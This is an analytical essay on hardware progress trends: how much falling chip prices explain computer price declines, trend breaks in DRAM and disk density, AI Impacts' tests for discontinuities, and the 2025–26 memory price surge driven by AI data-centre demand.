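Products that share an input can still improve at different rates. *The Role of Semiconductor Inputs in IT Hardware Price Decline* (Aizcorbe, Flamm and Khurshid, 2001) examines why quality-adjusted prices were falling much faster for computers than for communications equipment, although both contain a lot of chips. Quality-adjusted prices allow for improvements in what a product does, so a computer that costs the same as last year's but runs twice as fast counts as cheaper.

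Economists first blamed the gap on regulation of the telephone industry. But the gap outlasted the break-up of the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, and persisted in data networking, which governments hardly regulated. Others suspected that statisticians were measuring communications equipment badly, but better measurements still left a large gap.

Aizcorbe and colleagues looked at which chips each industry bought. An industry survey gave them sales of 12 classes of chip to six groups of customers, such as makers of computers, cars and consumer electronics. They then built a price index for each group. From one year to the next, the index is

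I = √[ Σ f₀(P₁/P₀) ÷ Σ f₁(P₀/P₁) ]

where P₀ and P₁ are a chip's prices in the earlier and later year, and f₀ and f₁ are its shares of the group's spending on chips in those years. The formula averages the price changes of the 12 classes, giving each class a weight that reflects spending in both years. Two groups of customers can therefore face different rates only if they buy different mixtures of chips.

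Makers of communications equipment bought a smaller share of their chips from the leading edge of Moore's law than computer makers did. Between 1991 and 1999 the price of microprocessors fell 52 percent a year and that of memory chips 31 percent. These chips made up 66 percent of computer makers' spending on chips in 1999, but only 14 percent of spending by makers of communications equipment, who bought mainly other kinds of logic, analog chips and microcontrollers (small processors that run a single device). Prices of those chips fell much more slowly, partly because their makers relied less on the newest factories. About 90 percent of the silicon area for microprocessors went through the most advanced manufacturing processes. The recorded share for analog chips was zero, though the industry's own researchers considered that figure a poor estimate.

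The table gives the yearly fall in the price of the chips that each group used:

| Chips used in | 1992–95 | 1995–99 | 1992–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 11.3% | 44.6% | 32.2% |
| Communications equipment | 3.3% | 23.3% | 15.3% |
| Consumer electronics | 2.3% | 21.8% | 14.0% |
| Cars | 4.0% | 18.2% | 12.4% |

(The paper's introduction gives 12 percent for communications. That appears to be a slip, since 12 is the figure for cars, and both the results table and the discussion of it have 15.)

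To get from chips to finished products, Aizcorbe and colleagues assumed that a product's price is its cost per unit times a markup. The change in price then splits into

change in product price = (chips' share of variable cost × change in chip price) + everything else

Variable costs, such as parts and wages, rise with output. If chips make up 30 percent of a product's variable costs and become 10 percent cheaper, those costs fall by 3 percent. "Everything else" covers other parts, markups, factory equipment and better design.

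They worked the formula through for 1998. According to industry estimates, chips made up 20 to 30 percent of the value of the computers that manufacturers shipped. Shipments were worth 1.508 times variable cost, which raises chips' share of variable cost to between 30.6 and 45.1 percent. Computer chips became 52.7 percent cheaper that year, so they lowered the price of computers by

0.306 × 52.7 = 16.1 points, or 0.451 × 52.7 = 23.8 points

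Computer prices fell 40.3 percent in all. Chips therefore account for 40 to 59 percent of the fall. The same steps give smaller figures for other products:

| In 1998 | Computers | Local-network equipment | Consumer audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in price of its chips | 52.7% | 31.6% | 30.4% |
| Chips' share of variable cost | 31–45% | 18–32% | 14–19% |
| Chips' contribution, in points | 16.1–23.8 | 5.7–10.0 | 4.3–5.7 |
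| Fall in product price | 40.3% | 29.5% | 15.8% |
| Share of the fall due to chips | 40–59% | 20–34% | 27–36% |

Computer prices fell 10.8 points more than local-network equipment prices. Chips alone would have produced a gap of 10.4 to 13.8 points, which is enough to explain the whole difference.

The result is less certain than the close match suggests. Network equipment and telephone switches, the only communications products with usable prices, made up about 30 percent of spending on communications equipment. The switch prices for 1998 were only estimates, scaled up from network prices by a ratio from earlier years. When Aizcorbe and colleagues included switches, the gap between the two industries shrank to 7 points, and chips accounted for more than all of it. They also had to assume that the price of a given class of chip changed equally for all buyers, which is doubtful for chips designed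 for one customer.

The formula is also exact only for small changes, and a fall of 52.7 percent is large. Redoing the calculation with logarithms, which handle large changes better, raises the share for computers to between 44 and 65 percent and barely changes the share for network equipment.

More fundamentally, the study assumes, without testing it, that any fall in chip costs is fully passed on to computer prices, and it assigns the rest of the price change to "everything else". So "chips explain 40 to 59 percent" is an accounting result, not an estimate of what would have happened to computer prices if chips had stopped improving. 1998 was also an unusual year, since the chips in computers had been getting cheaper by an average of 32 percent a year.

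Products that share an input can improve at different rates. Each benefits from improvements in the input in proportion to how much of it the product uses, and the benefit also depends on which version it uses. About half of the fall in computer prices came from sources other than chips, including disk drives and displays, which matter much less in communications equipment.

### Why a change of pace is better evidence

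Any two things that grow steadily will seem closely related. Suppose that A grows at rate g and B at rate h, so that log A = a + gt and log B = b + ht. Solving the first equation for time and substituting it into the second gives

log B = b + (h/g) × (log A − a)

If two quantities grow exponentially at steady rates, their logarithms have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever the rates are. This would be true of transistor counts and disk capacity, but also of transistor counts and the power of electric motors. Electric motors and magnetic resonance scanners have also improved exponentially, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). The same research covers 28 areas of technology and finds exponential growth in all of them, at yearly rates that vary widely. Magee counts more than 40 long-run cases, with rates from about 1 to 45 percent, and nobody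 thinks that transistors drove most of them.

What can separate a common cause from two unrelated trends is a bend. If an input speeds up or slows down, products that depend on it should change pace soon afterwards, and products that don't depend on it should carry on as before. The formula for pass-through even predicts by how much, as long as everything else stays the same:

change in the product's pace = chips' cost share × change in the chips' pace

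Trends in computing have bent at least four times, when main memory moved onto chips in the 1970s, when chip prices fell faster in the second half of the 1990s, when Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s, and when DRAM progress slowed after about 2010.

### Memory moves onto chips

The earliest of these changes is probably the best evidence in the record for a shared driver. Ma and Patterson reprint the computer scientist John McCallum's list of memory prices from 1957 onwards. In 1960, main memory was made of tiny magnetic rings called cores, and IBM charged the equivalent of about $5.2 billion per gigabyte. By January 1973, another maker's core memory cost $399 million per gigabyte, a fall of 18 percent a year.

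Then computer makers switched to memory chips. In January 1976 a small add-on board of memory chips cost the equivalent of $40.7 million per gigabyte, and in January 1987 the price on McCallum's list was $176,167, a fall of 39 percent a year. Memory was already getting cheaper before it contained any transistors, but its price fell about twice as fast once it was made as chips too. The comparison is rough, because it rests on four prices from different kinds of seller. Allowing for inflation would widen the difference, since prices in general rose faster in the later period.

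This is what the first premise implies should happen when a product starts to use the shared input. Communication had a change of pace in the same decade, but for its own reasons. The wireless data rate grew about 5 percent a year until 1979 and about 51 percent a year afterwards, and Amaya and Magee credit the idea of the cellular network, which divides a region into small cells so that many users can reuse the same radio frequencies. They found no break in the trend when radio systems later moved from analogue to digital, which is where one might have expected chips to make the difference. (Their third measure, the number of bits that a given slice of the radio spectrum carries, rose by a steady 15 percent a year for more than a century. They attribute that mostly to better ways of encoding the signal, which they class as software.)

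### The faster 1990s

After 1995, chip prices fell much faster for every group of customers that Aizcorbe and colleagues studied. The yearly fall rose from 11 percent to 45 percent for computer makers, and from 3 percent to 23 percent for makers of communications equipment. One cause seems to have been at work across several industries. The formula predicts the largest effect on computers. With 1998's cost shares, the faster fall in chip prices would make computer prices drop 10 to 15 percentage points a year faster, and prices of communications equipment 4 to 6 points faster.

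Economists disagree about why chip prices began falling faster. Dale Jorgenson, an economist who studied the link between computers and growth, connected the change to the shorter interval between manufacturing generations, but that can explain only part of it. Flamm estimates that the shorter interval would add about nine percentage points to the yearly fall in cost per transistor, whereas the yearly fall in the price of computer makers' chips increased by 33 points.

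Much of the rest seems to have come from the market. Year-by-year indexes from Aizcorbe and colleagues show that prices for the two most important kinds of chip moved very differently. Memory prices fell only 7 percent in total from 1992 to 1995, while worldwide sales of memory chips rose from $15 billion to $53 billion. Over the next three years, prices dropped by more than 90 percent and sales fell to $23 billion. That pattern looks like a shortage followed by a glut. Because the shortage had held prices up, the later fall looks more like a new trend than it was.

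Microprocessors had no such pause. Their price fell 42 percent a year before 1995 and 62 percent a year from then to 1999. Shrinking profit margins are the likely cause of the faster decline. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, used data on Intel's operations to separate the effects of cheaper manufacturing and thinner margins, and found that Intel's markups on microprocessors shrank substantially. More competition would also lower prices by forcing a dominant seller to accept thinner margins. A company can cut its markup only so far, so this source of falling prices has to run out. Flamm (2014), in *Causes and Economic Consequences of Diminishing Rates of Technical Innovation*, later described the late 1990s as a period of unusually rapid progress.

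The episode partly supports the shared-driver argument. Chip prices affected several industries at once, and those industries changed pace together. But their shared driver was the price of chips, which in these years depended on Intel's margins and the state of the memory market as well as on transistor size.

Progress in disk storage also accelerated in this period, or was at least rapid. According to the National Academies' account of an industry symposium held when processors were nearing 2 gigahertz, one speaker said the cost per bit of magnetic storage had been falling even faster than that of chips. If so, cheaper chips can't be the only cause, because a component can't by itself make a product improve faster than the component does. The new read heads of 1990 and 1997 are a more natural explanation, and shared demand from computer buyers may also have contributed.

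### The end of Dennard scaling

In the mid-2000s, transistors kept shrinking, but shrinking them no longer raised clock rates, which levelled off. If all the computing metrics had depended on the same thing, they should all have slowed down at this point.

When clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, most of the other trends continued, at least for a while. The number of transistors on a microprocessor kept doubling about every two years. The physicists' record of how much processing power a million dollars bought fits a doubling time of 1.3 years until about 2010. Physicists can analyse each particle collision separately, so their programs split almost perfectly across many cores, and extra cores were nearly as good for them as faster ones. People whose programs could not be split saw much less improvement from the same chips. DRAM doesn't need a fast clock to become cheaper, and its price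 trend shows no obvious break in the mid-2000s either.

So one event slowed improvement in the speed of a single task, but not in the metrics that depended on density. This is consistent with smaller transistors being a cause of progress, but it also means that "Moore's law" combined two inputs, density and speed, which happened to improve together for about 30 years.

Official statistics can give a false picture of such breaks. In the American producer price index, chip prices fell rapidly until the early 2000s and barely fell after that, even though microprocessors were still improving quickly. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel attribute this to the index's method, which follows the price of the same chip over time. Around the mid-2000s, Intel substantially changed how it priced its processors, and from then on the method probably understated the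 fall. Tracking only existing chips can miss progress that comes as a better chip at the old price. Indexes that estimate the value of each characteristic of a chip avoid this problem. Comparing changes of pace across metrics therefore requires checking whether the metric changed or only the way of measuring it.

### DRAM slows down

The clearest later break is in the price of main memory. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* uses two sets of data, and they agree well:

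| Data | Whole period | Yearly fall | Since 2010 | Time for a tenfold fall, since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCallum's list, 1957–2018 | Tenfold in 5.1 years | 36% | 15% | 14 years |
| Objective Analysis, 1991–2019 | Tenfold in 5.8 years | 33% | 12% | 18.5 years |

The agreement would be stronger support if the two sets were known to be independent, but AI Impacts could not establish this. Objective Analysis, a market research firm, may have drawn on McCallum's list. The 36 percent also averages very different periods, since the early part of the list is mostly core memory. The slowdown after 2010 is a little sharper when measured against the 39 percent a year of 1976 to 1987 than against that average.

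AI Impacts notes that the long-run halving time of about a year and a half is close to the time transistors took to double, and that cheaper transistors may be the reason, but it didn't investigate this. The slowdown is better evidence for the connection than the similar rates. It came when DRAM makers were struggling to shrink the capacitor in each cell, while logic chips were still getting denser. Main memory left the common trend for a reason specific to it, and at a different time from the speed of single tasks.

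It is unclear whether disks slowed down at the same time. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* charts purchases of both processors and disks, and reports that these records "do not exclude a marked slow down" from about 2010. A few purchases over three years cannot establish a new trend, and a slowdown in disks would not show that disks depend on transistors, since magnetic recording has limits of its own.

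Ma and Patterson report that flash capacity still doubles every three years, while DRAM growth is slowing. The two kinds of memory come from the same industry, often from the same companies, and both once improved by shrinking their cells. Flash has kept growing because manufacturers stack its cells in layers.

Network prices changed on yet another schedule. The physicists' chart shows a sudden break in how much long-distance capacity a million dollars bought, and the break coincides with the end of the European telephone monopolies. The technology need not have changed at that moment, because the price of bandwidth depends on the seller's market power as well as on cables and switching equipment, and a government can change that market power by law. Of the four areas, communication most often changed pace for reasons separate from the other three.

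### Memory in the 2020s

Growth in DRAM capacity has kept slowing up to 2026. The largest common DRAM chip held 8 gigabits in 2014, and Ma and Patterson expect the next fourfold increase to have taken more than ten years, compared with three to six years for earlier ones. That would lengthen the doubling time from between 1.5 and 3 years to more than five.

The price of memory has also begun to depend on its type. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data to the processors that train and run AI systems. Its peak bandwidth per stack has risen from 128 gigabytes a second in the 2013 generation to 2,048 in the 2026 generation. That is four doublings in 13 years, which is slow for computing. Much of the latest doubling came from extra connections, because the number of pins doubled while the top speed of each pin fell from 9.8 to 8 gigabits a second.

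The price of HBM also rose by 35% between 2023 and 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price of DDR4, an older and simpler type of DRAM, fell by 46% per gigabyte and 55% per unit of bandwidth between 2022 and 2025. Ma and Patterson attribute the rise in HBM prices to the difficulty of making and packaging taller stacks of denser chips.

Their HBM prices come from a bank's 2024 report, so the last year of the series was presumably a forecast. The DDR4 figures cover only three years of a volatile market, and the price of an ageing product can fall without memory becoming cheaper to make. Dayo and colleagues, who estimate that the cost of a byte of DRAM has been flat for over a decade, would probably not read the DDR4 prices as a return to the old trend. Prices of all kinds of memory then surged in 2026 because of unexpected demand, though Ma and Patterson expect HBM and ordinary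 DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run.

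## Whether any computing metric jumped

The third premise, that no computing metric ever jumped, has been formally tested only once, and only for communication. AI Impacts ran its calculation on 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, and telecommunications was the only computing hardware among them. Two other cases, chess programs and image recognition, concern AI software. AI Impacts did not test processor speed or the prices of memory and storage. The claim that these metrics never jumped is an impression people get from straight lines on logarithmic charts.

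Published figures are good enough for a rough test of each computing metric. They show no clear jump forward since the invention of the transistor. Computing speed probably jumped shortly before that, and memory prices have recently risen back to the levels of many years ago.

### What AI Impacts found

Of the full set of 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had one of a century or more. AI Impacts counted 88 jumps from 63 separate events. Most of these are doubtful because the earlier trend was too irregular to give a clear prediction. Only ten events produced a large jump that the researchers also judged robust. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987.

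These shares overstate how common jumps are, since the researchers mostly picked suspected cases. This selection also makes the telecommunications result slightly more informative, because someone had suggested telecommunications as a case of sudden progress and it turned out not to be one.

Jumps were also more common in some kinds of metric than in others. Sixteen trends tracked "product features", which are desirable but not the point of the product, such as the size of a ship. Thirteen of these had a jump, with an average of 4.6 jumps per trend. Another six trends measured roughly what a product is for, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. Only two of those had a jump, and neither jump was as large as a century of progress. Processor speed and the price of a gigabyte are more like the second group, so one would expect few jumps in them even without a shared driver,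 though six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Transatlantic message time, which people rarely include in the story of computing, did jump in the nineteenth century. The telegraph cable of 1858 cut the time needed to send a short message across the Atlantic by the equivalent of 2,085 years of past progress. That cable failed after about a month, and its replacement in 1866 counted as another jump, of 1,335 years. But the first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The telegraph greatly reduced latency but did not at first increase the amount of data that people could send.

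### Optical fibre

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) measures progress in communication by the bandwidth-distance product, which is the bits per second a line carries multiplied by the distance a signal can travel before it must be regenerated. The values were read off Govind Agrawal's chart of the main communication technologies from 1840 to 2015.

Their answer depended on the curve. If progress before fibre was exponential, fibre arrived 27 years early, which is a moderate jump. The next two or three systems may also count as jumps, depending on where one divides the record into separate trends. But if the record is a double exponential, it has no jump of more than ten years. In a double exponential, the logarithm of the quantity itself grows exponentially:

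log y = A × e^(ct)

A quantity on such a curve might grow from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million, at equal intervals, so its doubling time keeps getting shorter. AI Impacts thought that this curve fitted better and concluded that fibre was not a jump.

The choice of curve is a weak argument by itself. The curve fits well, but it was fitted to the whole record, including fibre and everything after it, and an engineer in 1975 did not have those later points. Nearly any acceleration also looks smooth against a curve that accelerates.

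A better argument is that Agrawal's chart leaves out minor systems. The best coaxial cable system, which entered service in 1975, carried 274 million bits per second and needed a repeater about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried only 45 million bits per second but could go up to ten kilometres between repeaters. The products are

coaxial cable: 274 million × 1 km = 274 million bit-kilometres per second
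optical fibre: 45 million × 10 km = 450 million bit-kilometres per second

So the first commercial fibre was about 1.6 times as good as the best copper. In the coaxial era the metric improved by about 11 percent a year, at which rate a gain of 1.6 times takes a little under five years:

ln(450 ÷ 274) ÷ ln(1.11) ≈ 4.8 years

AI Impacts allows for a gap of up to a factor of two, or about six years of progress. At the same rate, a 27-year lead would be a gap of about 17 times. Most of the apparent jump therefore seems to come from missing points on the chart. Early fibre was a modest improvement over copper, but then improved much faster than copper had.

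AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in two other measures, the bandwidth-distance product of fibre systems alone from 1975 to 2000 and the bandwidth of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. Transatlantic bandwidth grew faster between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. This surge was too gradual to count as a jump and too brief to count as a trend break. AI Impacts suspects that telecommunications companies overinvested during the dot-com bubble and then had little reason to add capacity.

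In January 2023 the group added a warning that its telecommunications study contains uncorrected errors, though it thinks they probably don't change the conclusion. The exact figures, including the 27 years, are less reliable than the overall result.

### How much improvement a jump takes

Fibre came close to the threshold partly because progress before it was slow. If a metric improves by a factor g each year, and s years have passed since the last record, then a product that is J years early must improve on that record by

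improvement = g^(J + s)

With s at zero, the smallest improvement that counts as a jump varies enormously between computing metrics:

| Metric | Yearly change | For a 10-year jump | For a 100-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth-distance product, coaxial era | up 11% | 2.8-fold | 34,000-fold |
| Price of DRAM since 2010 | down 15% | 5-fold | 11 million-fold |
| Disk density, 1971 to about 1990 | up 25% | 9-fold | 5 billion-fold |
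| Computing power, 1940–2001 | up 55% | 80-fold | 11 quintillion-fold |
| Price of DRAM, 1957–2018 | down 36% | 87-fold | 24 quintillion-fold |

A new DRAM chip would have had to sell for about 1/87 of the going price per gigabyte to count as a moderate jump against the long-run trend. A threefold improvement would have been a jump for coaxial cable but only about two and a half years of ordinary progress for DRAM. So researchers tested only the area where a jump was easiest to find.

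Memory's switch from magnetic cores to chips in the 1970s comes closest to a jump in the memory record. Core memory had been getting about 18 percent cheaper a year. Between January 1973 and January 1976, the price on McCallum's list then fell from $399 million per gigabyte for cores to $40.7 million for a board of chips, which gives

ln(399 ÷ 40.7) ÷ −ln(0.82) − 3 = 11.5 − 3 = 8.5 years

At $30 million per gigabyte, the new boards would have passed the ten-year threshold, but this calculation probably overstates their lead because it skips the prices in between. Rambler's *Исследование показало, что память подешевела в миллиарды раз*, a Russian news summary of a longer version of the list, gives a price of about $180 million per gigabyte by the mid-1970s. With that as the previous record, the chip boards' lead looks several years shorter.

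### The break of the 1940s

The biggest change in the pace of computing progress came before the transistor. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), an earlier version of the same research, he found that efficiency improved perhaps tenfold in the century before World War II, and that computing power then grew by an average of 55 percent a year from 1940 to 2001.

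A tenfold gain in a century is about 2.3 percent a year. In logarithmic terms, the new pace was 19 times the old one:

ln(1.55) ÷ ln(1.023) ≈ 19

One year at the new pace therefore equaled about 19 years of progress at the old one, so computing was about 18 years ahead of the old trend after the first year. By AI Impacts' measure, that is a moderate jump, even if the metric only changed pace and no single machine stood out. Any machine a little more than ten times as good as its predecessor would have been a large jump, a century ahead of the old trend, because the whole previous century had brought only a tenfold gain. A gain of that size is easy to believe, since electronic computers with vacuum tubes replaced calculators that worked with gears and relays in the 1940s.

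The claim that no computing metric ever jumped is probably false if the record starts before World War II. Supporters of the shared-driver argument can reasonably limit the claim to the years since transistors were invented, because transistors cannot explain earlier progress. But growth in that period was 55 percent a year, so a jump equal to only ten years of progress would require an 80-fold improvement.

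The choice of measure also matters. The ends of Nordhaus's range differ by a factor of about 45, which is nearly nine years of progress at 55 percent a year. Switching from one standard to another in the middle of a series could create most of a moderate jump without any change in the machines.

Nordhaus's rough totals are at least consistent. Growth of 55 percent a year for 61 years multiplies computing power by about 400 billion, and the earlier tenfold gain brings that to about 4 trillion. In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) put the gain in computing power since 1900 at 1 trillion- to 5 trillion-fold, measured in either constant dollars or labour.

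In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) examined the years since 2001 to test whether slower progress in computing could explain why productivity has grown slowly in many countries since the mid-2000s. They included new types of chip and cloud computing, which a series of ordinary processors would leave out. The cost of computation fell rapidly, in line with its long-run trend, until the decline slowed from the mid-2010s, about ten years after clock rates levelled off. The end of Dennard scaling doesn't show up as a break in cost for buyers who could use the newer chips and services, and neither study reports a jump.

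### Disk density in the 1990s

Disk storage has the clearest trend break after the war, and it came just as new technology arrived. The Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit sq in* reports that areal density grew 50 percent a year from 1956 to 1971 and about 25 percent a year for the next 20 years. Growth became much faster after the first drives with magnetoresistive heads. Grochowski and Halem (2003), in the *IBM Systems Journal*, chart growth of 60 percent and then 100 percent a year, and mark the arrival of magnetoresistive and giant magnetoresistive heads on the same curve.

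IBM's first drive with a magnetoresistive head was only a small step. According to StorageNewsletter's *History (1990): MR Read Head HDD Introduced*, it held 107 million bits per square inch in 1990. Starting from the 780,000 bits of 1971, the old trend predicted

780,000 × 1.25^19 ≈ 54 million

The new drive had about twice that density, which put it roughly three years ahead. A ten-year jump would have needed about 500 million bits per square inch. IBM's next model, in 1991, reached 132 million, a gain of 23 percent, which was still about the old pace. The new head made faster growth possible, but the growth came gradually.

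A yearly gain of 60 percent equals about two years of progress at the old rate. The annual doubling that came after the next type of head arrived in 1997 equals about a year and a half of progress at the 60 percent rate. Both are far less than a jump of ten years' progress in a single year.

Over a decade, though, the difference became large. White reported in 2001 that density had grown nearly ten million times since 1956, which implies almost 20 billion bits per square inch. That is about 150 times the 1991 figure, whereas growth of 25 percent a year would have produced a ninefold gain. By 2001 disks were about 12 years ahead of their old trend, though no single product had been more than a few years early.

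The fast growth soon ended. Semiconductor Digest's *Hard disk-drive technology revolutionizes processing* (2004) puts growth at about 30 percent a year over the previous three years, not far from the rate before the new heads. The Computer History Museum credits the surge to thin-film disks and more intelligent interfaces as well as better read heads.

### The memory price surge of 2025–26

Since late 2025, memory prices have risen to levels last seen many years earlier. The best long record is Stanford DAM's *Memory Prices*, a dataset that David Shim maintains. It uses McCallum's list up to mid-2024 and, after that, the cheapest new consumer memory on Amazon each month. The prices are the lowest advertised, so they may differ from what large buyers pay, and they are not adjusted for inflation.

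The last price in McCallum's list is $1.53 per gigabyte in July 2024, according to IlSoftware.it's *Prezzi delle memorie dal 1957 al 2026*. By August 2026, DDR5, the current standard for computer memory, cost $11.41 to $13.28 per gigabyte, according to Stanford data cited in Tom's Hardware's *Scientist says RAM pricing has reverted to normalized 2007 levels*. In 2024 dollars, that is $10.94 to $12.74, about seven to eight times the 2024 price.

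The two prices are for different products, because the 2024 figure is for the older DDR4. *How much more expensive are RAM, SSDs and HDDs* (Buchmann, 2026) avoids this problem by following the same popular products at a Swiss retailer from August 2025 to August 2026. The DDR5 modules cost 4.5 times as much as a year earlier, and the DDR4 modules 2.5 times as much.

The same arithmetic that measures a jump can measure this reversal. If prices normally fall by a share r each year, then after s years

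years behind trend = ln(new price ÷ old price) ÷ −ln(1 − r) + s

The last term is there because the price should have kept falling while it was rising. The table applies this to the long-run and post-2010 rates that AI Impacts found for DRAM:

| Comparison | Price rise | Years behind the 36% trend | Years behind the 15% trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford data, July 2024 to August 2026 | 7.2 to 8.3 times | 6.5 to 7 | 14 to 15 |
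| Same DDR5 modules, one year | 4.5 times | 4 | 10 |
| Same DDR4 modules, one year | 2.5 times | 3 | 7 |

The rise in DDR5 prices is about as large as a moderate jump when measured against the recent trend, but much smaller than one when measured against the long-run trend. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress. A price rise is a setback, so strictly speaking it can't count, however large it is.

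Most news stories instead report when memory last cost this much. Daniel Lemire, a computer scientist, wrote in August 2026 that the price per unit had returned to its 2007 level and that the surge had undone about 20 years of progress. Using the Stanford data, Tom's Hardware found that memory prices last matched current DDR5 prices in 2008, or in 2011 after adjusting for inflation. The inflation-adjusted comparison is fairer and gives a setback of 15 years. This agrees with the calculation at 15 percent a year, since both count the slow progress of the 2010s. The same price increase would have undone far fewer years of progress in the 1980s, when memory prices fell much faster.

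Other memory prices rose by different amounts. Engadget's *Here's how much RAM cost in 2020 vs. 2026* (2026) found 32 gigabytes of DDR4 for $198 in October, or about $6 per gigabyte, which is twice the 2020 price and half the price of DDR5. But wholesale DDR4 was at a record price. According to Notebookcheck (2026), an 8-gigabit (one-gigabyte) chip cost $25 on contract in August, 8.6 times as much as in June 2016. Shop prices of $6 are hard to explain unless shops were still selling older stock, in which case the retail figures understate the setback.

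The surge was fast, but it came in several consecutive steps. The sharpest known step was in the first quarter of 2026, when contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 93 to 98 percent, according to the market researcher TrendForce, cited by Engadget. A near doubling undoes about four years of progress at 15 percent a year.

Factories could still fit as many bits on a memory chip during this time, but buyers wanted more chips than the factories could make. Woods and Wong (2026), in *Massive demand from AI data centers drives up computer memory prices*, attribute the shortage to demand from AI data centres. They quote the computer reviewer Steve Burke's estimate that OpenAI's Stargate project alone needs 40 percent of the world's supply. Buchmann adds that the three main manufacturers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, have moved production towards high-bandwidth memory and server memory, which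 earn more per chip.

Flash and hard disks also became more expensive, though by much less. IlSoftware.it reports that in the Stanford data, the price of the cheapest consumer flash drive roughly tripled, from a low of $0.033 per gigabyte to $0.098 in June 2026. Flash had fallen to that low from about $2.50 per gigabyte in 2010, or by roughly 27 percent a year if the low came in 2023 or 2024. On that trend, flash would have reached its June 2026 price about six years earlier. Buchmann found that prices rose 121 percent for solid-state drives and 94 percent for hard disks in the year to August 2026. At the long-run pace of magnetic storage, that increase puts hard disks about three years behind.

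The rise in disk prices is more surprising, because disks hardly depend on memory chips. Demand from the same buyers is a likely link. According to Buchmann, Western Digital, which makes disks, and Kioxia, which makes flash, had also cut production of consumer drives after the low prices of 2023 and 2024. So storage and memory prices rose together instead of falling, for reasons that had little to do with transistor size.

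Memory prices have risen sharply before. Rambler reports that a gigabyte cost $840 to $1,000 in 1998 and 1999, then about $2,350 in 1999–2000, a rise that undid about two years of progress at the long-run rate. Another rise took the price to about $7 in 2017–18. Both times the price later started falling again. The present surge differs mainly in being larger and in following a decade of already slow progress.

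Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent for flash in the fourth quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that the firm expects quarterly DRAM price increases to shrink from 5–10 percent at the start of 2027 to 0–5 percent at the end, which would add 8 to 31 percent over the year. According to TechSpot (2026), the head of SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply even after 2030. The new factories that could ease the shortage will open in 2028 at the earliest. If prices then fall as quickly as they rose, the surge will look like a larger version of the one in 2000. If they stay high, it will count as a trend break in the price of memory, even though the chips kept improving.

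## Whether a shared input explains the absence of jumps

No computing metric has clearly jumped ahead of its trend since the invention of the transistor. The usual explanation is that the metrics share a steady driver, but a shared driver passes on sudden changes as readily as gradual ones. If transistors had shrunk to a tenth of their size in a single year, processor speed would probably have risen sharply and the price of memory fallen sharply at the same time. The explanation therefore also needs a reason why the driver itself was steady.

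### How a jump in the driver reaches each metric

A simple model makes this exact. Let D be the driver's level, counted in doublings, and split the level of a metric M into parts:

log₂M = a + bD + ct + noise

Here a is the metric's starting level, b is the number of doublings it gains for each doubling of the driver, and t is time in years. The metric's own trend, c, is the number of doublings a year it gains from everything else. The noise is whatever remains, including any jump specific to this metric. If the driver gains d doublings a year, the metric gains bd + c.

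Now let the driver improve by J doublings at once. The metric rises by bJ doublings, and dividing by its yearly growth turns that into years:

jump in the metric = bJ ÷ (bd + c) = s × (J ÷ d)

J ÷ d is the driver's jump in years, and s = bd ÷ (bd + c) is the share of the metric's growth that comes from the driver. A metric that depends wholly on the driver has s = 1, so it jumps by the same number of years as the driver, however fast it normally grows.

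Suppose the driver doubles every two years and then improves fourfold overnight. That is two doublings, or four years of progress.

| Metric | b | c | Normal doubling time | Sudden improvement | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly dependent | 1 | 0 | 2 years | 4 times | 4 years |
| Wholly dependent, weaker response | 0.5 | 0 | 4 years | 2 times | 4 years |
| Half dependent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 years | 2 times | 2 years |
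| Independent | 0 | 0.5 | 2 years | none | 0 years |
| Dependent, with costs rising elsewhere | 1 | −0.1 | 2.5 years | 4 times | 5 years |

In the last row, something other than the driver gets worse every year, as the cost of processing silicon did. The driver then accounts for more than all of the metric's growth, so a jump in the driver equals more years of usual progress in the metric than in the driver.

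Partial dependence makes it much harder for a metric to reach the ten-year threshold. If the driver doubles every two years, a wholly dependent metric reaches the threshold when the driver suddenly improves 32-fold. A half-dependent metric needs a 20-year jump in the driver, about a 1,000-fold improvement. Aizcorbe and colleagues attributed 40 to 59 percent of the fall in computer prices in 1998 to chips. At that share, a sudden fall in chip prices equal to ten years of progress would have put computer prices only four to six years ahead.

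The formula also assumes that an improvement reaches the metric immediately, but manufacturers need time to redesign their products around a new chip. If the fourfold improvement reached a wholly dependent metric in equal parts over four years, the metric would double every year instead of every two years. Each of those years would bring two years of progress at the usual rate, so the jump would appear as a short period of faster growth.

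A shared driver raises the chance that no metric jumps. Suppose that each of five metrics has a 20 percent chance of jumping in 50 years. If their drivers are independent, the chance that none jumps is 0.8^5, or 33 percent. If all five depend wholly on one driver with the same 20 percent chance, they jump together or not at all, and the chance that none jumps is 80 percent. The expected number of jumps is one in both cases. A shared driver also makes a record without jumps weaker evidence, because five smooth trends that depend wholly on one driver count as only one observation.

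Steady improvement in transistors also cannot explain why disk density and fibre capacity grew smoothly, because they depended on transistors only slightly or in part. Progress in their own technologies must have been smooth too. A good explanation of smoothness therefore has to apply to chips and, ideally, to magnetic coatings and glass.

### Many small improvements

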